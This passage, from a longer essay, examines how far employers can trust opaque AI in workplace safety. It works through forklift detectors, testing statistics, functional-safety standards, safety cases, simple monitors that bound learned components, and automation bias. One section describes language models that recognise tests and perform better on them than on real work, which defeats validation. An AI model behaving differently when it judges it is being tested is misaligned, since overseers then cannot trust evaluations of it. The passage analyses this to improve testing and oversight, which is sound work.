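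Hatherley points out that this can also change who looks more reliable. A system may be more reliable than doctors across a whole population but less reliable for patients with a particular disease, and there is no obvious reason to prefer one comparison over the other. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, accept a related limit. Performance scores summarise past cases with known answers, so somebody facing a new case can't tell from them whether to rely on the system or on their own judgement. Ferrario and colleagues treat past success as one indicator of reliability among several.

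Durán (2025) defends reliabilism against the philosopher Paul Humphreys's objection that one sufficiently serious error can be grounds for no longer calling an algorithm reliable, even if it barely affects the average. If a truck brakes correctly a million times and then drives into someone standing in plain view under bright lights, the average hardly changes, but a sensible employer would still take the whole fleet out of service. A reliabilist can agree with that decision, because a failure in such easy conditions suggests a fault that could recur. The employer is responding to this evidence about how the detector tends to behave, as well as to how terrible the accident was.

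A harder problem for reliabilism is that a system can become unreliable without anyone noticing. On Durán's definition, justification depends on whether the algorithm really is reliable. If a scratched lens halves the brake's detection rate, the employer is no longer justified in relying on the brake, even though nothing seems to have changed. The employer therefore needs a way to detect the change before somebody is hurt.

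Doboszewski and Elder, who are generally optimistic about opaque methods, would trust them in astronomy only where other methods provide independent checks. In one project they mention, researchers trained a model on about 20,000 galaxies that people had classified, then ran it on around 700,000. Experts can look again at any galaxy that seems odd. Astronomers can wait until next year to correct a mistake, but a check on a forklift's brake has to work within about a second, so the choice is limited to things like a laser scanner, a barrier or an alert driver.

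Even an employer interested only in results has some reason to value explanations. *The virtues of interpretable medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2022) defends interpretability against the charge that prioritising it over accuracy is a "lethal prejudice", partly because doctors may prefer systems they can interpret to more accurate black boxes. This preference matters because a system helps only if people use it. If safety staff are right 85% of the time by themselves and follow a 94% accurate black box in half their cases, chosen without regard to difficulty, they will be right 89.5% of the time overall. They would do better by always following a readable model that is 91% accurate. Explanations made afterwards might also help, since *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that even approximate ones can make doctors working with AI more accurate. An employer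 can measure whether either benefit appears on a particular site.

### Do people ask more of machines than of each other?

Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, argue that critics of opaque systems often apply a double standard, because they expect an account of a system's inner workings but nobody expects people to account for their brain activity. People can give reasons for their decisions, but those reasons may not be what actually led to them. A loan officer might sincerely cite an applicant's income when a smart suit and a good first impression mattered more. Likewise, a site manager who turns away a contractor may blame the paperwork without realising that he simply disliked the man.

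Zerilli and colleagues want similar explanations from machines, covering the main factors behind a decision at a level of detail people can use. They criticise a House of Lords committee that wanted regulators to be able to require more transparent AI in safety-critical fields, even if it was somewhat less accurate. In their view, such a rule could keep powerful systems out of the fields that would benefit most from them, because the systems fail a standard that human experts don't meet either.

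In a psychological study summarised by Young (2022) for the British Psychological Society, Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues suggest that people mistakenly believe they understand how other people decide. This may be one reason people hold this double standard and demand more transparency from machines, but there could still be good reasons for the demand.

Günther and Kasirzadeh (2021), in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, give two such reasons. They illustrate the first with Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 Max that crashed in 2018, killing 189 people. Software that adjusted the aircraft's angle relied heavily on one sensor, and when that sensor sent a false reading, the software pushed the nose down. People usually explain each other's behaviour by their beliefs, and in those terms the software "believed" that the nose was too high. That explanation is of little use for preventing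 another crash, which requires knowing that the design let one faulty sensor cause a disaster. Engineers can inspect and change a design far more easily than a pilot's brain, and Günther and Kasirzadeh argue that this control makes people more responsible for what the machine does.

Their other reason is that some networks respond to pixel combinations for which people have no concept. An explanation in terms of beliefs and reasons should help people predict what a system will do next. If the only available explanation loosely translates what the network responds to into familiar ideas, it may not help them do this, and they have to examine the design instead.

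The Boeing example supports a narrower conclusion than it may seem to, because nobody needed to interpret a neural network to see the danger of relying on one sensor. Similarly, a forklift buyer should examine everything around the learned detector, including which sensors feed it, what the truck does when one fails, and whether anything else can apply the brake. The buyer can demand all of this without giving up any accuracy, even if nobody can explain the network.

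Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, accepts for the sake of argument that people and machines are equally opaque, but replies that human opacity is more predictable. People's minds developed slowly and work in broadly similar ways, whereas AI systems vary widely and change fast. Hill's examples are AI that could destroy humanity and AI that discovers new forms of discrimination, but the point also applies to less dramatic dangers. Employers know that drivers get tired, hurry before a break and look at their phones, so they can plan for it. Few managers would think to plan for a detector failing to recognise somebody because of the pattern on a jacket.

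Hill also says the difference might disappear if there were one kind of opaque AI that changed slowly and that people had observed for a long time. His argument therefore supports keeping a well-tested version unchanged as much as it supports making it understandable.

Zerilli and colleagues are right that the lack of a full account of a system's inner workings is not enough to reject it, since that would rule out human judgement as well. But a person's stated reason is useful even when it wasn't the real cause. If a supervisor says that he approved entry to a tank because the gas reading was clean, a colleague can look at the reading and ask when somebody took it. Software that approves entry could allow the same check by displaying the reading and its time. (What workers themselves are owed by way of reasons is a further question.)

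### When the supervisor and the system disagree

A supervisor who disagrees with another engineer can ask what the engineer saw, and one of them may realise that they overlooked something. The supervisor can't question an opaque system in this way. Hatherley's "reconciliation problem" is the question of how far people should change their minds when a system they don't understand contradicts them. Computational reliabilism suggests following whichever of the two, person or system, is more reliable.

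Suppose a supervisor and a system each judge whether 10,000 jobs are safe to start. The supervisor is right 90% of the time and the system 94%, and their errors are independent.

- Both are right on 8,460 jobs (0.90 × 0.94).
- Only the system is right on 940 (0.10 × 0.94).
- Only the supervisor is right on 540 (0.90 × 0.06).
- Both are wrong on 60 (0.10 × 0.06).

They disagree on 940 + 540 = 1,480 jobs, and the system is right on 940 of those, or about 64%. That is a much weaker reason to defer to the system than 94% would be. When they agree, they are right more than 99% of the time, so a disagreement is a useful sign that a job needs another look.

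If the supervisor always defers to the system, wrong decisions fall from 1,000 to 600. A supervisor who knows when to overrule the system can do better. Suppose that in 300 of the disagreements the supervisor has noticed something the system never receives, such as a smell of solvent, and is right in 250 of them. In the other 1,180 disagreements, the supervisor is right in 290 and the system in 890. Overruling the system in those 300 cases and deferring in the rest leads to 50 + 290 mistakes, plus the 60 cases where both are wrong, for a total of 400.

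Ferrario and colleagues call this kind of result, in which a person and a system together outperform either alone, "complementarity", and note that researchers still struggle to achieve it in experiments. The supervisor in the example needs to know what information the system uses, but not how the system combines it. A list of its inputs showing that it has no data on smells would be enough.

Employers rarely know both accuracy figures so precisely. Hatherley argues that the main weakness of telling people to defer to the more reliable judge is that, in many real settings, nobody has established which one that is.

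### Stopping if either one says "unsafe"

Counting wrong decisions treats every mistake as equally bad, which is seriously misleading when one kind can kill. Suppose that 500 of the 10,000 jobs are unsafe, and that the supervisor and the system are each as accurate on unsafe jobs as on safe ones. The employer could use any of four rules.

| Rule | Unsafe jobs allowed to start | Safe jobs stopped |
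|---|---|---|
| Follow the supervisor | 50 | 950 |
| Follow the system | 30 | 570 |
| Stop if either says "unsafe" | 3 | 1,463 |
| Stop only if both say "unsafe" | 77 | 57 |

Following the system beats following the supervisor on both counts. But stopping a job if either one flags it as unsafe cuts the number of dangerous jobs that go ahead from 30 to 3, because a dangerous job then goes ahead only if both miss the danger. This rule also stops 893 more safe jobs than following the system does, or about 33 extra needless stops for each extra danger caught. It is therefore better whenever a miss is more than 33 times as bad as a needless stop. For work inside a tank, a miss could kill several people while a needless stop might delay a crew by two hours, so the rule is easily better.

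The supervisor judges 920 jobs unsafe that the system classifies as safe. The system is right about 893 of them, or 97%, so anyone who considers only which of the two is more likely to be right will let all 920 go ahead. The other 27 jobs are dangerous, and a 3% chance of danger is far too high if the danger is death, even though the supervisor is probably mistaken about any given job.

At two hours each, the 893 extra stops still take up almost 1,800 hours, or about 66 hours for each additional dangerous job caught. Nearly three-quarters of all stops under this rule are needless, which could tempt crews to work around it. An employer can reduce the delay by having each stop trigger a quick check, such as a second gas test, instead of a final refusal. If the check takes 15 minutes, the time lost falls to about eight hours for each additional dangerous job caught.

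As with detectors from two suppliers, a supervisor's check adds less protection if the supervisor and the system tend to miss the same dangers. In the worst case, all 30 jobs still go ahead. A supervisor who walks to the tank and looks inside adds much more protection than one who rereads the form.

Some work cannot be stopped safely. A crane that halts halfway through a lift leaves its load hanging, and switching off a mine's ventilation fan can let gas build up. For such jobs, the employer has to work out beforehand which action would do the least harm if the alarm is false, and which if it is true.

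## How much testing would show that such a system is safe enough?

An employer who trusts a detector because it is reliable needs evidence of how often it fails. Testing gives good evidence about common failures. If a forklift's automatic brake fails to stop for one person in 20, a tester who steps in front of the truck 100 times should see about five failures. If it fails for one person in 10,000, the tester will almost certainly see none, but would usually also see none with a brake that fails ten times as often.

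### What a clean test record shows

Suppose a detector fails on each trial with probability *p*, independently of the other trials. The chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. After *n* trials without a failure, a tester can work out which values of *p* would have made that result unlikely, usually meaning a chance below 5%. The borderline value satisfies (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is very nearly −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*.

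After *n* failure-free trials, the 95% upper bound on the failure probability is about 3/*n*, a result statisticians call the rule of three. If the true probability were higher, *n* trials would produce at least one failure more than 95% of the time.

To support a claim that the forklift's detector misses fewer than 1 person in 1,000, testers therefore need about 3,000 trials without a miss. If it misses one person during the test, they need about 4,700 trials in total to support the same claim. Even a detector that misses only 1 person in 10,000 has a 26% chance of failing the 3,000-trial test by missing at least one person.

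For machines that work continuously, engineers usually state failure rates per hour. Supporting a claim that the rate is below one failure per 10 million hours takes about 30 million failure-free hours. That is about 3,400 years on one machine running day and night, or 3.4 years on 1,000 machines. A large fleet can justify a target this strict. If a supplier's 1,000 trucks each run 4,000 hours a year for ten years, they work 40 million hours in total, and even one failure per 10 million hours would mean about four failures.

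Software engineers faced this problem in aviation decades ago. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Testers running one copy would wait over a million years, on average, to see it fail. If they ran 10,000 copies at once, they would still wait an average of 114 years for the first failure.

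Testing would still take too long if programmers fixed bugs as they found them. Butler and Finelli used data on a program that failed on 98% of inputs after programmers removed one bug and on 0.08% after they removed six. At that rate of improvement, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the aviation target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached the same conclusion by a different argument. They calculated that if a program has run for 1,000 hours without failure, and we know nothing else about it, there is an even chance that it will run for another 1,000 hours before it fails, and only a 10% chance that it will run for another 9,000. Anyone who claims much higher reliability must have other grounds, such as knowledge of how the program works.

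### What "representative" assumes

The rule of three holds only if the trials are a fair sample of the situations in which the system will be used. Littlewood and Strigini stress that a program's reliability always depends on where people use it, and that nobody knew how to convert a result from one environment into a prediction for another. For the forklift, the 3,000 trials would have to be separate occasions with the warehouse's own mix of clothing, postures, lighting and truck speeds. A 3,000-frame video of one person crossing an aisle is much closer to one trial than to 3,000.

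A representative test can still provide little evidence about unusual cases. If 1% of the people who step into the truck's path are crouching, 3,000 trials will include about 30 of them. If there are no misses in any of the trials, the upper bound on the miss rate is about 1 in 1,000 overall but about 1 in 10 for crouching people. Testers can stage another 3,000 trials in which everyone crouches, but only if they have thought to test for crouching.

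Staging encounters between people and trucks makes testing much faster, because driving down empty aisles doesn't test whether the system misses people. At two minutes each, 3,000 staged trials take 100 hours. But people who know a truck is coming may move differently from people who don't.

Test runs can be quicker for software that approves work permits, because it handles few requests a day and answers each in seconds. Butler and Finelli calculated that a program receiving one input a day could be shown to meet the aviation target in about 1.3 years, if each test took a tenth of a second. But they point out that testers also have to check whether each answer was right. If an expert needs 20 minutes to judge a permit, judging 3,000 permits takes 1,000 hours.

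### How engineers approve ordinary safety devices

A safety function is a machine function, such as an emergency stop, whose failure would increase the risk of injury. Functional safety engineering tries to make sure these functions work when needed. Its main general standard, the International Electrotechnical Commission's IEC 61508, sets four safety integrity levels (SILs). A higher level allows fewer dangerous failures. The table adds how much failure-free testing the rule of three would require for each level.

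| Level | Failures per demand, if needed at most once a year | Clean trials required | Dangerous failures per hour, if needed more often | Clean hours required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | Below 1 in 10 | 30 | Below 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 (34 years) |
| SIL 2 | Below 1 in 100 | 300 | Below 1 in 1 million | 3 million (340 years) |
| SIL 3 | Below 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | Below 1 in 10 million | 30 million (3,400 years) |
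| SIL 4 | Below 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | Below 1 in 100 million | 300 million (34,000 years) |

People step in front of forklifts far more than once a year, so the hourly figures would apply to the brake.

Engineers don't reach these levels by testing alone. They know fairly well how fast relays and sensors wear out, so they can calculate how often a part will fail and add a second one in case it does. A second copy doesn't protect against a design mistake, because both copies contain it. IEC 61508 prescribes ways of working to guard against design mistakes, and these become stricter at higher levels. Engineers write down exactly what the function must do, keep the design simple, have other people review it, and test it against each written requirement. For a basic emergency stop, a reviewer can read the circuit diagram and confirm that pressing the button always cuts the power.

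Good working methods don't prove that a program meets a numerical target either. Littlewood and Strigini quote aviation guidance of the time that set no numerical limits for software errors, because no available method could confirm them with enough confidence. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing at SIL 4 while recognising how difficult it is to demonstrate very high reliability that way. The British nuclear industry's more cautious guidelines never allowed engineers to assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, however carefully it was written.

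It would therefore be unfair to reject a learned detector merely because testing can't prove that it almost never fails, since the same is true of ordinary software. But reviewers can also check ordinary software by reading it, and they lose most of that evidence with a learned detector. A reviewer can find the code that handles a stuck button in an emergency stop's program, for example, but no part of a neural network corresponds to the requirement to stop for someone who is crouching. In *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, the safety engineer Ladkin (2024) notes that the techniques in IEC 61508 don't work for software whose internal structure people can't analyse, and that using statistics instead is controversial.

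### Where the standards for learned components stand

In January 2024, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published guidance on this problem. *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, usually known as TR 5469, acknowledges that mature functional safety standards do not deal with AI and that some forbid it. It sorts AI technology into three classes by how far engineers can develop and review it with existing methods: fully for Class I, partly for Class II, and not at all for Class III.

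It also grades how close the AI comes to the safety function. On a forklift, a network that decides when to brake would be at level A1, the closest. A learned route planner that keeps trucks out of busy aisles would be at level C, because it changes how often the brake has to act but isn't part of the braking system. Software that counts pallets would be at level D if engineers had isolated it so that it could not affect the brake.

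TR 5469 contains no requirements, but Ladkin observes that courts may still treat such a document as a guide to good professional practice. He also argues that the document's general picture of AI, in which ordinary software consults a learned model, does not fit some experimental aircraft in which a neural network adjusts the flight controls directly.

A successor that sets requirements, the TS 22440 series, is still unfinished. DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, a project notice from Germany's standards body, describes Part 1 as requirements to be used alongside existing functional safety standards. The comment period for the committee draft of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, which contains worked examples, closed on 11 April 2026. In October 2026, the engineering paper *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion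 in confined spaces* still described the standard as under development. According to a proposal on the website of BSI, Britain's standards body, gaps in the existing general standards make it difficult for industries to adopt AI.

Carmakers have more guidance. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, published in 2024 as ISO/PAS 8800, covers the quality of training data, ways to contain failures and the evidence a manufacturer needs. *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that another road-vehicle standard, ISO 21448, deals with hazards that arise when a function works correctly but is inadequate. An example is a detector that has no broken part or programming error but was trained on too few examples of crouching people. Forklift makers can borrow these ideas, though neither standard was written for warehouses.

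For now, a supplier who puts a learned component in a safety function has to justify it without a finished general standard. Kindermann (2025), head of functional safety at the sensor maker Pepperl+Fuchs, expects that if he had to defend using AI in a safety function today, people would ask why he took the risk. In *ISO and IEC Technical Specifications on Functional Safety and AI*, a message to a mailing list for safety engineers, he adds that at some point he might instead have to explain why he hadn't used AI that would have prevented an accident.

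### A safety case for the forklift

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular place. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) describes AMLAS, a method for building safety cases for learned components. Under AMLAS, the argument is meaningful only if it covers the wider system and its setting, so a detector's accuracy score can't be a safety case by itself. *RISC-V Functional Safety for Autonomous Automotive Systems* (2026) cites several works on safety cases for machine learning, including one by Borg and colleagues for a car's pedestrian emergency braking system.

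Suppose a warehouse has 20 forklifts with drivers, and the supplier wants to show that they will hit somebody less than once in ten years. The argument could rest on six claims:

1. The supplier knows the main ways in which a truck could hit someone. The evidence is accident records, interviews with drivers and packers, and a walk around the site.
2. The truck stops in time once the brake comes on. Engineers measure its stopping distance with the heaviest load on a wet floor.
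3. The detector recognises people in the truck's path. Testers have staged 3,000 representative trials without a miss.
4. The truck slows to a crawl if the detector can't work. Engineers cover the lens, unplug the camera and knock it out of line to check.
5. Something else usually prevents a collision when the detector misses a person. The evidence is the drivers' own record.
6. The first five claims will stay true. The supplier freezes the model, and the employer records close calls and has the tests repeated after any change to the site.

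If 20 trucks each run 4,000 hours a year and somebody steps into each truck's path once an hour, that happens 80,000 times a year. The tests support a miss rate below 1 in 1,000, so the system could miss somebody up to 80 times a year. If drivers catch 19 out of 20 of those misses, up to four people a year could still be hit. The real figure may be far lower, but the evidence can't rule out four, which is 40 times the target.

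To close this gap with testing alone, the supplier would have to show that the miss rate is below 1 in 40,000. That would take 120,000 trials without a miss, or 4,000 hours at two minutes each. The supplier could instead add a second safeguard that stops the truck in 99 of every 100 cases that both the detector and the driver miss. The upper estimate would then fall to 0.04 collisions a year, or one in 25 years, and showing that the safeguard fails at most 1 time in 100 would take only 300 trials without a failure.

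Those 300 trials have to resemble the cases that the detector and driver miss, because a safeguard that passes other trials might still fail in those cases. A second camera with its own network would be a poor safeguard, because two learned detectors are likely to miss some of the same people. A device that works on a different physical principle would be better.

### Using a simple device to limit the learned one

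The laser scanner, which stops the truck for any object within a set distance, is one such device. Its program is short, so engineers can inspect all of its logic and approve the scanner by conventional methods. If the detector fails to recognise a worker, the scanner can still stop the truck.

The main drawback is slower operation. The standard ISO 13855 relates the position of a protective device to how fast people approach and how quickly the machine stops, according to *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026). Suppose a forklift at 10 km/h takes 0.3 seconds to react and then slows by 2 metres per second every second. It stops after 1.7 seconds, having travelled 2.8 metres. A person walking towards it at 1.6 metres per second covers another 2.7 metres in that time, so the scanner has to detect the person from about 5.5 metres away.

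Few crowded aisles have 5.5 metres of clear floor ahead of every truck, so the truck would keep stopping for pallets. Slowing it to 5 km/h cuts the distance to 2.5 metres but lengthens a 60-metre trip from 22 seconds to 43. Under British law, an employer who rejects the scanner would have to show that such delays are grossly disproportionate to the risk. The scanner can't help someone who steps out one metre in front of a moving truck, so blind corners still need barriers or a lower speed limit. It can also miss anything above or below its beam.

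The learned detector can recover some of the lost time. If it recognises a person 15 metres away and slows the truck early, the scanner rarely has to make a hard stop. This is safe only while the detector cannot overrule the scanner. A warehouse manager who is tired of stops for hanging plastic might ask the supplier to let the detector cancel them. Avoiding a collision would then depend on the network again, and the evidence about the scanner would no longer support the safety case.

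A fatal crash in 2018 illustrates the danger of making a car's braking depend on how its software classifies objects. Ladkin recounts how an experimental Uber car killed a woman walking her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's sensors had detected her, but its software kept reclassifying her in the last five seconds, and the car did not brake until a fraction of a second before the collision. Uber had disabled Volvo's automatic brake in favour of its own. A rule to brake for any solid object would not have depended on classifying her, but on a public road it might also cause dangerous stops for harmless objects.

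Where no simple sensor can do the job, engineers can sometimes check the learned component's behaviour instead. *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) proposes pairing a complex AI component with a simpler monitor that can put the system into a safe state. Engineers can verify the monitor's logic mathematically. On a forklift, the monitor could slow the truck whenever a detected person disappears from one image to the next, too quickly to have left the aisle. But it would not react to a person the detector had never registered.

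The hydrogen paper uses a similar separation in a confined space. Its AI predicts how leaking hydrogen will spread, to help operators judge the danger, while an independent emergency shutdown runs on conventional safety logic. A wrong prediction can't disable the shutdown, but it could still lead an operator to walk into gas, so the shutdown limits only some of the harm the AI can do.

A device of this kind needs something simple to measure and an action that is safe to take whenever the measurement looks bad. Work permits for tanks can have both, because an interlock can block entry whenever oxygen is below a fixed limit, no matter what the learned software recommends. Fatigue cameras have neither, because no simple sensor measures how close a driver is to falling asleep, and cutting the engine on a motorway could kill the driver. Software that ranks workplaces for inspection controls nothing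 that a device could stop, but an inspectorate can at least reserve some visits for workplaces chosen at random, so that a low score never rules out an inspection.

### Why an update weakens the evidence

Test results apply only to the version that was tested. Littlewood and Strigini note that correcting ordinary software can introduce a new fault worse than the old one. They see no way to regain confidence except to run the corrected program for a long time without a failure. TR 5469 raises the same problem for models that keep learning in use, because their behaviour gradually moves away from what testers examined.

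Suppose a supplier has 1,000 trucks running day and night and retrains the detector every three months. Each version then collects about 2.2 million hours. Even with no failures, those hours support only the claim that the failure rate is below 1 in 730,000 per hour, a limit almost 14 times as high as 1 in 10 million. After three and a half years, the supplier could advertise 30 million hours without an accident, but each version would have run for only about 2.2 million of them.

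The earlier hours are still some evidence that the supplier retrains its models competently. Littlewood and Strigini give a formula for this kind of track record. Someone who starts with no opinion and sees *n* successes in *n* attempts should put the chance of another success at (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After eight good updates, that is 90%, which leaves a 10% chance that the next update is bad. That is far too high for a brake if the track record is the only evidence.

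Engineers who change ordinary software can often show that the change does not affect the brake, for instance because they changed only the display, which runs on a separate computer. But retraining can alter any value in a network, and even experts may not be able to explain why the new version behaves differently. A practical response is to repeat the tests. If the supplier recorded its 3,000 staged trials and kept them out of the training data, it can run a new version on the recordings in minutes. It only has to test the physical brake again if the update affects it.

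Recordings lose their value if developers use them to choose between versions. Suppose ten candidate versions each miss 1 person in 1,000, and their errors are unrelated. Each has a 5% chance of getting through 3,000 trials without a miss, so there is a 40% chance that at least one will. The supplier could then release that version and report a perfect score that was mostly luck. An independent tester with fresh recordings would avoid this problem.

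### When a model can tell that it is being tested

Some general-purpose models now show signs of recognising tests, and may behave differently when they do. A forklift detector that only scores images is unlikely to have this problem, although it may respond to details found only in staged scenes, such as the same three testers in clean vests. The risk is greater with language models that draft procedures or review permits, because an invented company name or an unusually tidy request could be enough for them to tell a test from real work.

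Suppose a model that reviews permits overlooks a serious danger in 1 of every 10,000 dangerous requests that look like tests, but in 1 of every 100 that look real. It would have a 74% chance of passing 3,000 tests without an error. If it did, the rule of three would put its failure rate below 1 in 1,000, but in use it would overlook dangers in about 10 of every 1,000 dangerous requests. Another 30,000 tests of the same kind would make the supplier more confident without revealing this higher failure rate.

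This means test cases can't be assumed to represent real ones, and the usual remedy of making tests more varied may not fix the problem. It is better to give the model real requests while experienced staff continue to decide them, and then compare its decisions with theirs. After the employer starts using the model, staff can keep checking a random sample of its decisions, including permits it approved without flagging any concern.

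## Does leaving the final say to a person solve the problem?

When tests can't show that a system is safe enough, employers and lawmakers often let a person overrule it. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) reviews 41 laws, proposals and official documents about people's role in checking algorithms. Twenty restrict fully automated decisions, and 14 stress that officials must keep their discretion. The other seven call for "meaningful" oversight without defining it.

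A person with the final say makes workers safer only by catching dangers that the system misses, without adding too many new mistakes.

### What an overseer needs

To catch a system's mistakes, an overseer needs:

- time to notice the danger and act before anyone is hurt
- information that the system lacks, such as a smell or a tip-off
- the competence to judge the situation without the system's help
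- the authority to overrule the system
- no penalty for overruling it, even when this turns out to have been unnecessary

A forklift driver and a labour inspector meet these conditions to very different degrees.

| | Driver with an automatic brake | Inspector with a ranked list of workplaces |
|---|---|---|
| Time | About a second | Weeks |
| Extra information | Hears a shout, or knows that packers are working around the corner | Hears complaints and knows local firms |
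| Competence | Strong, if the driver still brakes by hand every day | Strong on site, but weaker at judging a workplace from a list |
| Authority | Can always brake | Depends on the inspectorate's rules |
| Penalty | May get complaints about slow deliveries | May get the blame if a workplace removed from the list has an accident |

The driver's main problem is having too little time to intervene. Suppose a colleague steps out 5 metres ahead of a forklift travelling at 10 km/h, and the detector misses him. Once the brakes are on, the truck needs about 1.9 metres to stop. A driver who takes a second to react travels 2.8 metres before braking and stops 30 centimetres short of him. A driver who also waits half a second to see whether the truck will brake by itself travels another 1.4 metres before braking and hits him.

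The driver therefore has to watch the aisle and brake as if the truck had no detector, rather than wait for its decision and then correct it. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge reached a stricter conclusion about industrial plants. She argued that failures which develop within a few seconds need a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs. If engineers can't provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she argued, they should not build the plant.

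Control-room operators often have more time to respond. In *Managing the unexpected*, Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025) tested 92 people, mostly chemical engineering students, on a simulated formaldehyde plant. In the hardest scenario, participants had to keep a reactor from overheating for 18 minutes, the time a colleague in the plant was expected to need to fix the cooling. A person can diagnose a fault in 18 minutes, although a flood of alarms also competed for participants' attention.

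Inspectors have far more time because they can take weeks to decide, but that mainly helps them remove safe workplaces that a model selected by mistake. South Korea's model picks 19,000 workplaces out of 3 million. Officials could review all 19,000 and remove the ones that seem safe. To find a dangerous workplace that the model left out, they would have to search the other 2.98 million, which would take almost 50,000 hours at one minute each.

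Inspectors also learn little about whether they were right to overrule the list. If they replace one workplace with another, they find out what is wrong at the one they visit, but usually not what they would have found at the one they dropped. By contrast, a driver who brakes for someone the detector missed knows at once that braking was right.

Employers can remove the power to overrule a system without changing any rule. A supervisor who may stop any job, but whose bonus depends on jobs starting on time, will tend to stop only the obviously dangerous ones, where a second opinion matters least.

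### Why better automation can make people worse at overseeing it

Designers automate the tasks they know how to specify and leave the rest to operators. Bainbridge argued that these remaining tasks are often the hardest, and that automation takes away the practice people need for them. An operator usually takes over after something has gone wrong, when the job requires more skill than routine work does. But manual skills fade without use, and people learn how a plant behaves mainly by running it.

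Operators also need to know what the plant is doing when they take over. Some who ran plants by hand came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the plant. An operator who has only been watching has much less information to act on when an alarm sounds. Bainbridge warned that the operators who monitored automated plants at the time relied on skills from years of manual work, and that the next generation would not have those skills. She concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need manual intervention, may require the greatest investment in operator training.

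Watching for rare failures is also difficult. Bainbridge wrote, citing experiments from 1950, that even highly motivated people can't keep their visual attention on something for more than about half an hour if very little happens. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

These limits probably affect a forklift driver less than they affect someone who watches 20 driverless trucks on a screen. Bainbridge noted that people who control a process by hand do notice unusual changes in whatever they look at as part of the job. A driver has to look down the aisle to steer, while the person at the screen has no reason besides monitoring to look at any particular truck.

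Even so, a better detector could make drivers less careful. In the earlier warehouse with 20 trucks, suppose the detector really does miss 80 people a year and the trucks hit the four whom the drivers also miss. The supplier then installs a detector that misses only eight people a year, or about one per truck every two and a half years. If drivers come to expect the brake to work and catch only half of those eight, the trucks still hit four people a year.

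Some evidence suggests that people respond to better systems in this way. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes an experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua in which recruiters assessed résumés with AI help. Those with the higher-quality AI read less carefully and did worse than those with a deliberately imperfect one. Drivers may be more careful than recruiters, though, because their mistakes can injure colleagues.

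### What people do when the machine is wrong

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, or to miss what the machine did not flag. The EU's AI Act requires suppliers of high-risk systems to help the people overseeing them stay aware of this bias. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that it is the only psychological bias the Act names.

*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions from what the radiologists believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the share fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

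The researchers made the AI wrong in 30% of the test cases, far more often than a system in clinical use would be, and no patient's treatment depended on the answers. The experiment therefore can't show how often wrong AI suggestions mislead people in hospitals. But it shows that people who could answer correctly by themselves can give a wrong answer because a machine suggested it, and that experience only partly protects them.

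When a forklift's detector misses a person, it gives no warning, so the driver has no suggestion to question. Sánchez describes a small study of this kind of error, in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI. On the cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median detection rate was 71% without it and 39% with it. If drivers reacted the same way, they would be least likely to notice a pedestrian when the detector had missed one.

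Warning people about automation bias may not be enough. In another trial in Sánchez's review, 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six cases and could consult a language model. Half of them got advice with serious errors in three of the cases, and this half reasoned less accurately than the other. The trial had no untrained doctors for comparison, so the course may have helped, but it did not prevent the problem.

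People also follow bad advice from other people. Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy by a similar amount whether they thought it came from an AI or from a human expert. So replacing the machine with a confident colleague would not necessarily make the person checking the work more critical.

### Do people lose skills they no longer use?

The best-known recent evidence on loss of skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look in the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that began using AI in late 2021 to highlight possible growths. After that, the centres used it on some days but not others. The researchers compared 795 examinations done without AI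 in the three months before its introduction with 648 done without AI in the three months after.

The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Before the AI was introduced, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients. Afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4% of the patients they examined without it, or 60 fewer patients in every 1,000 (95% confidence interval 16 to 105). The number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed, so the doctors may have been missing mostly less serious growths.

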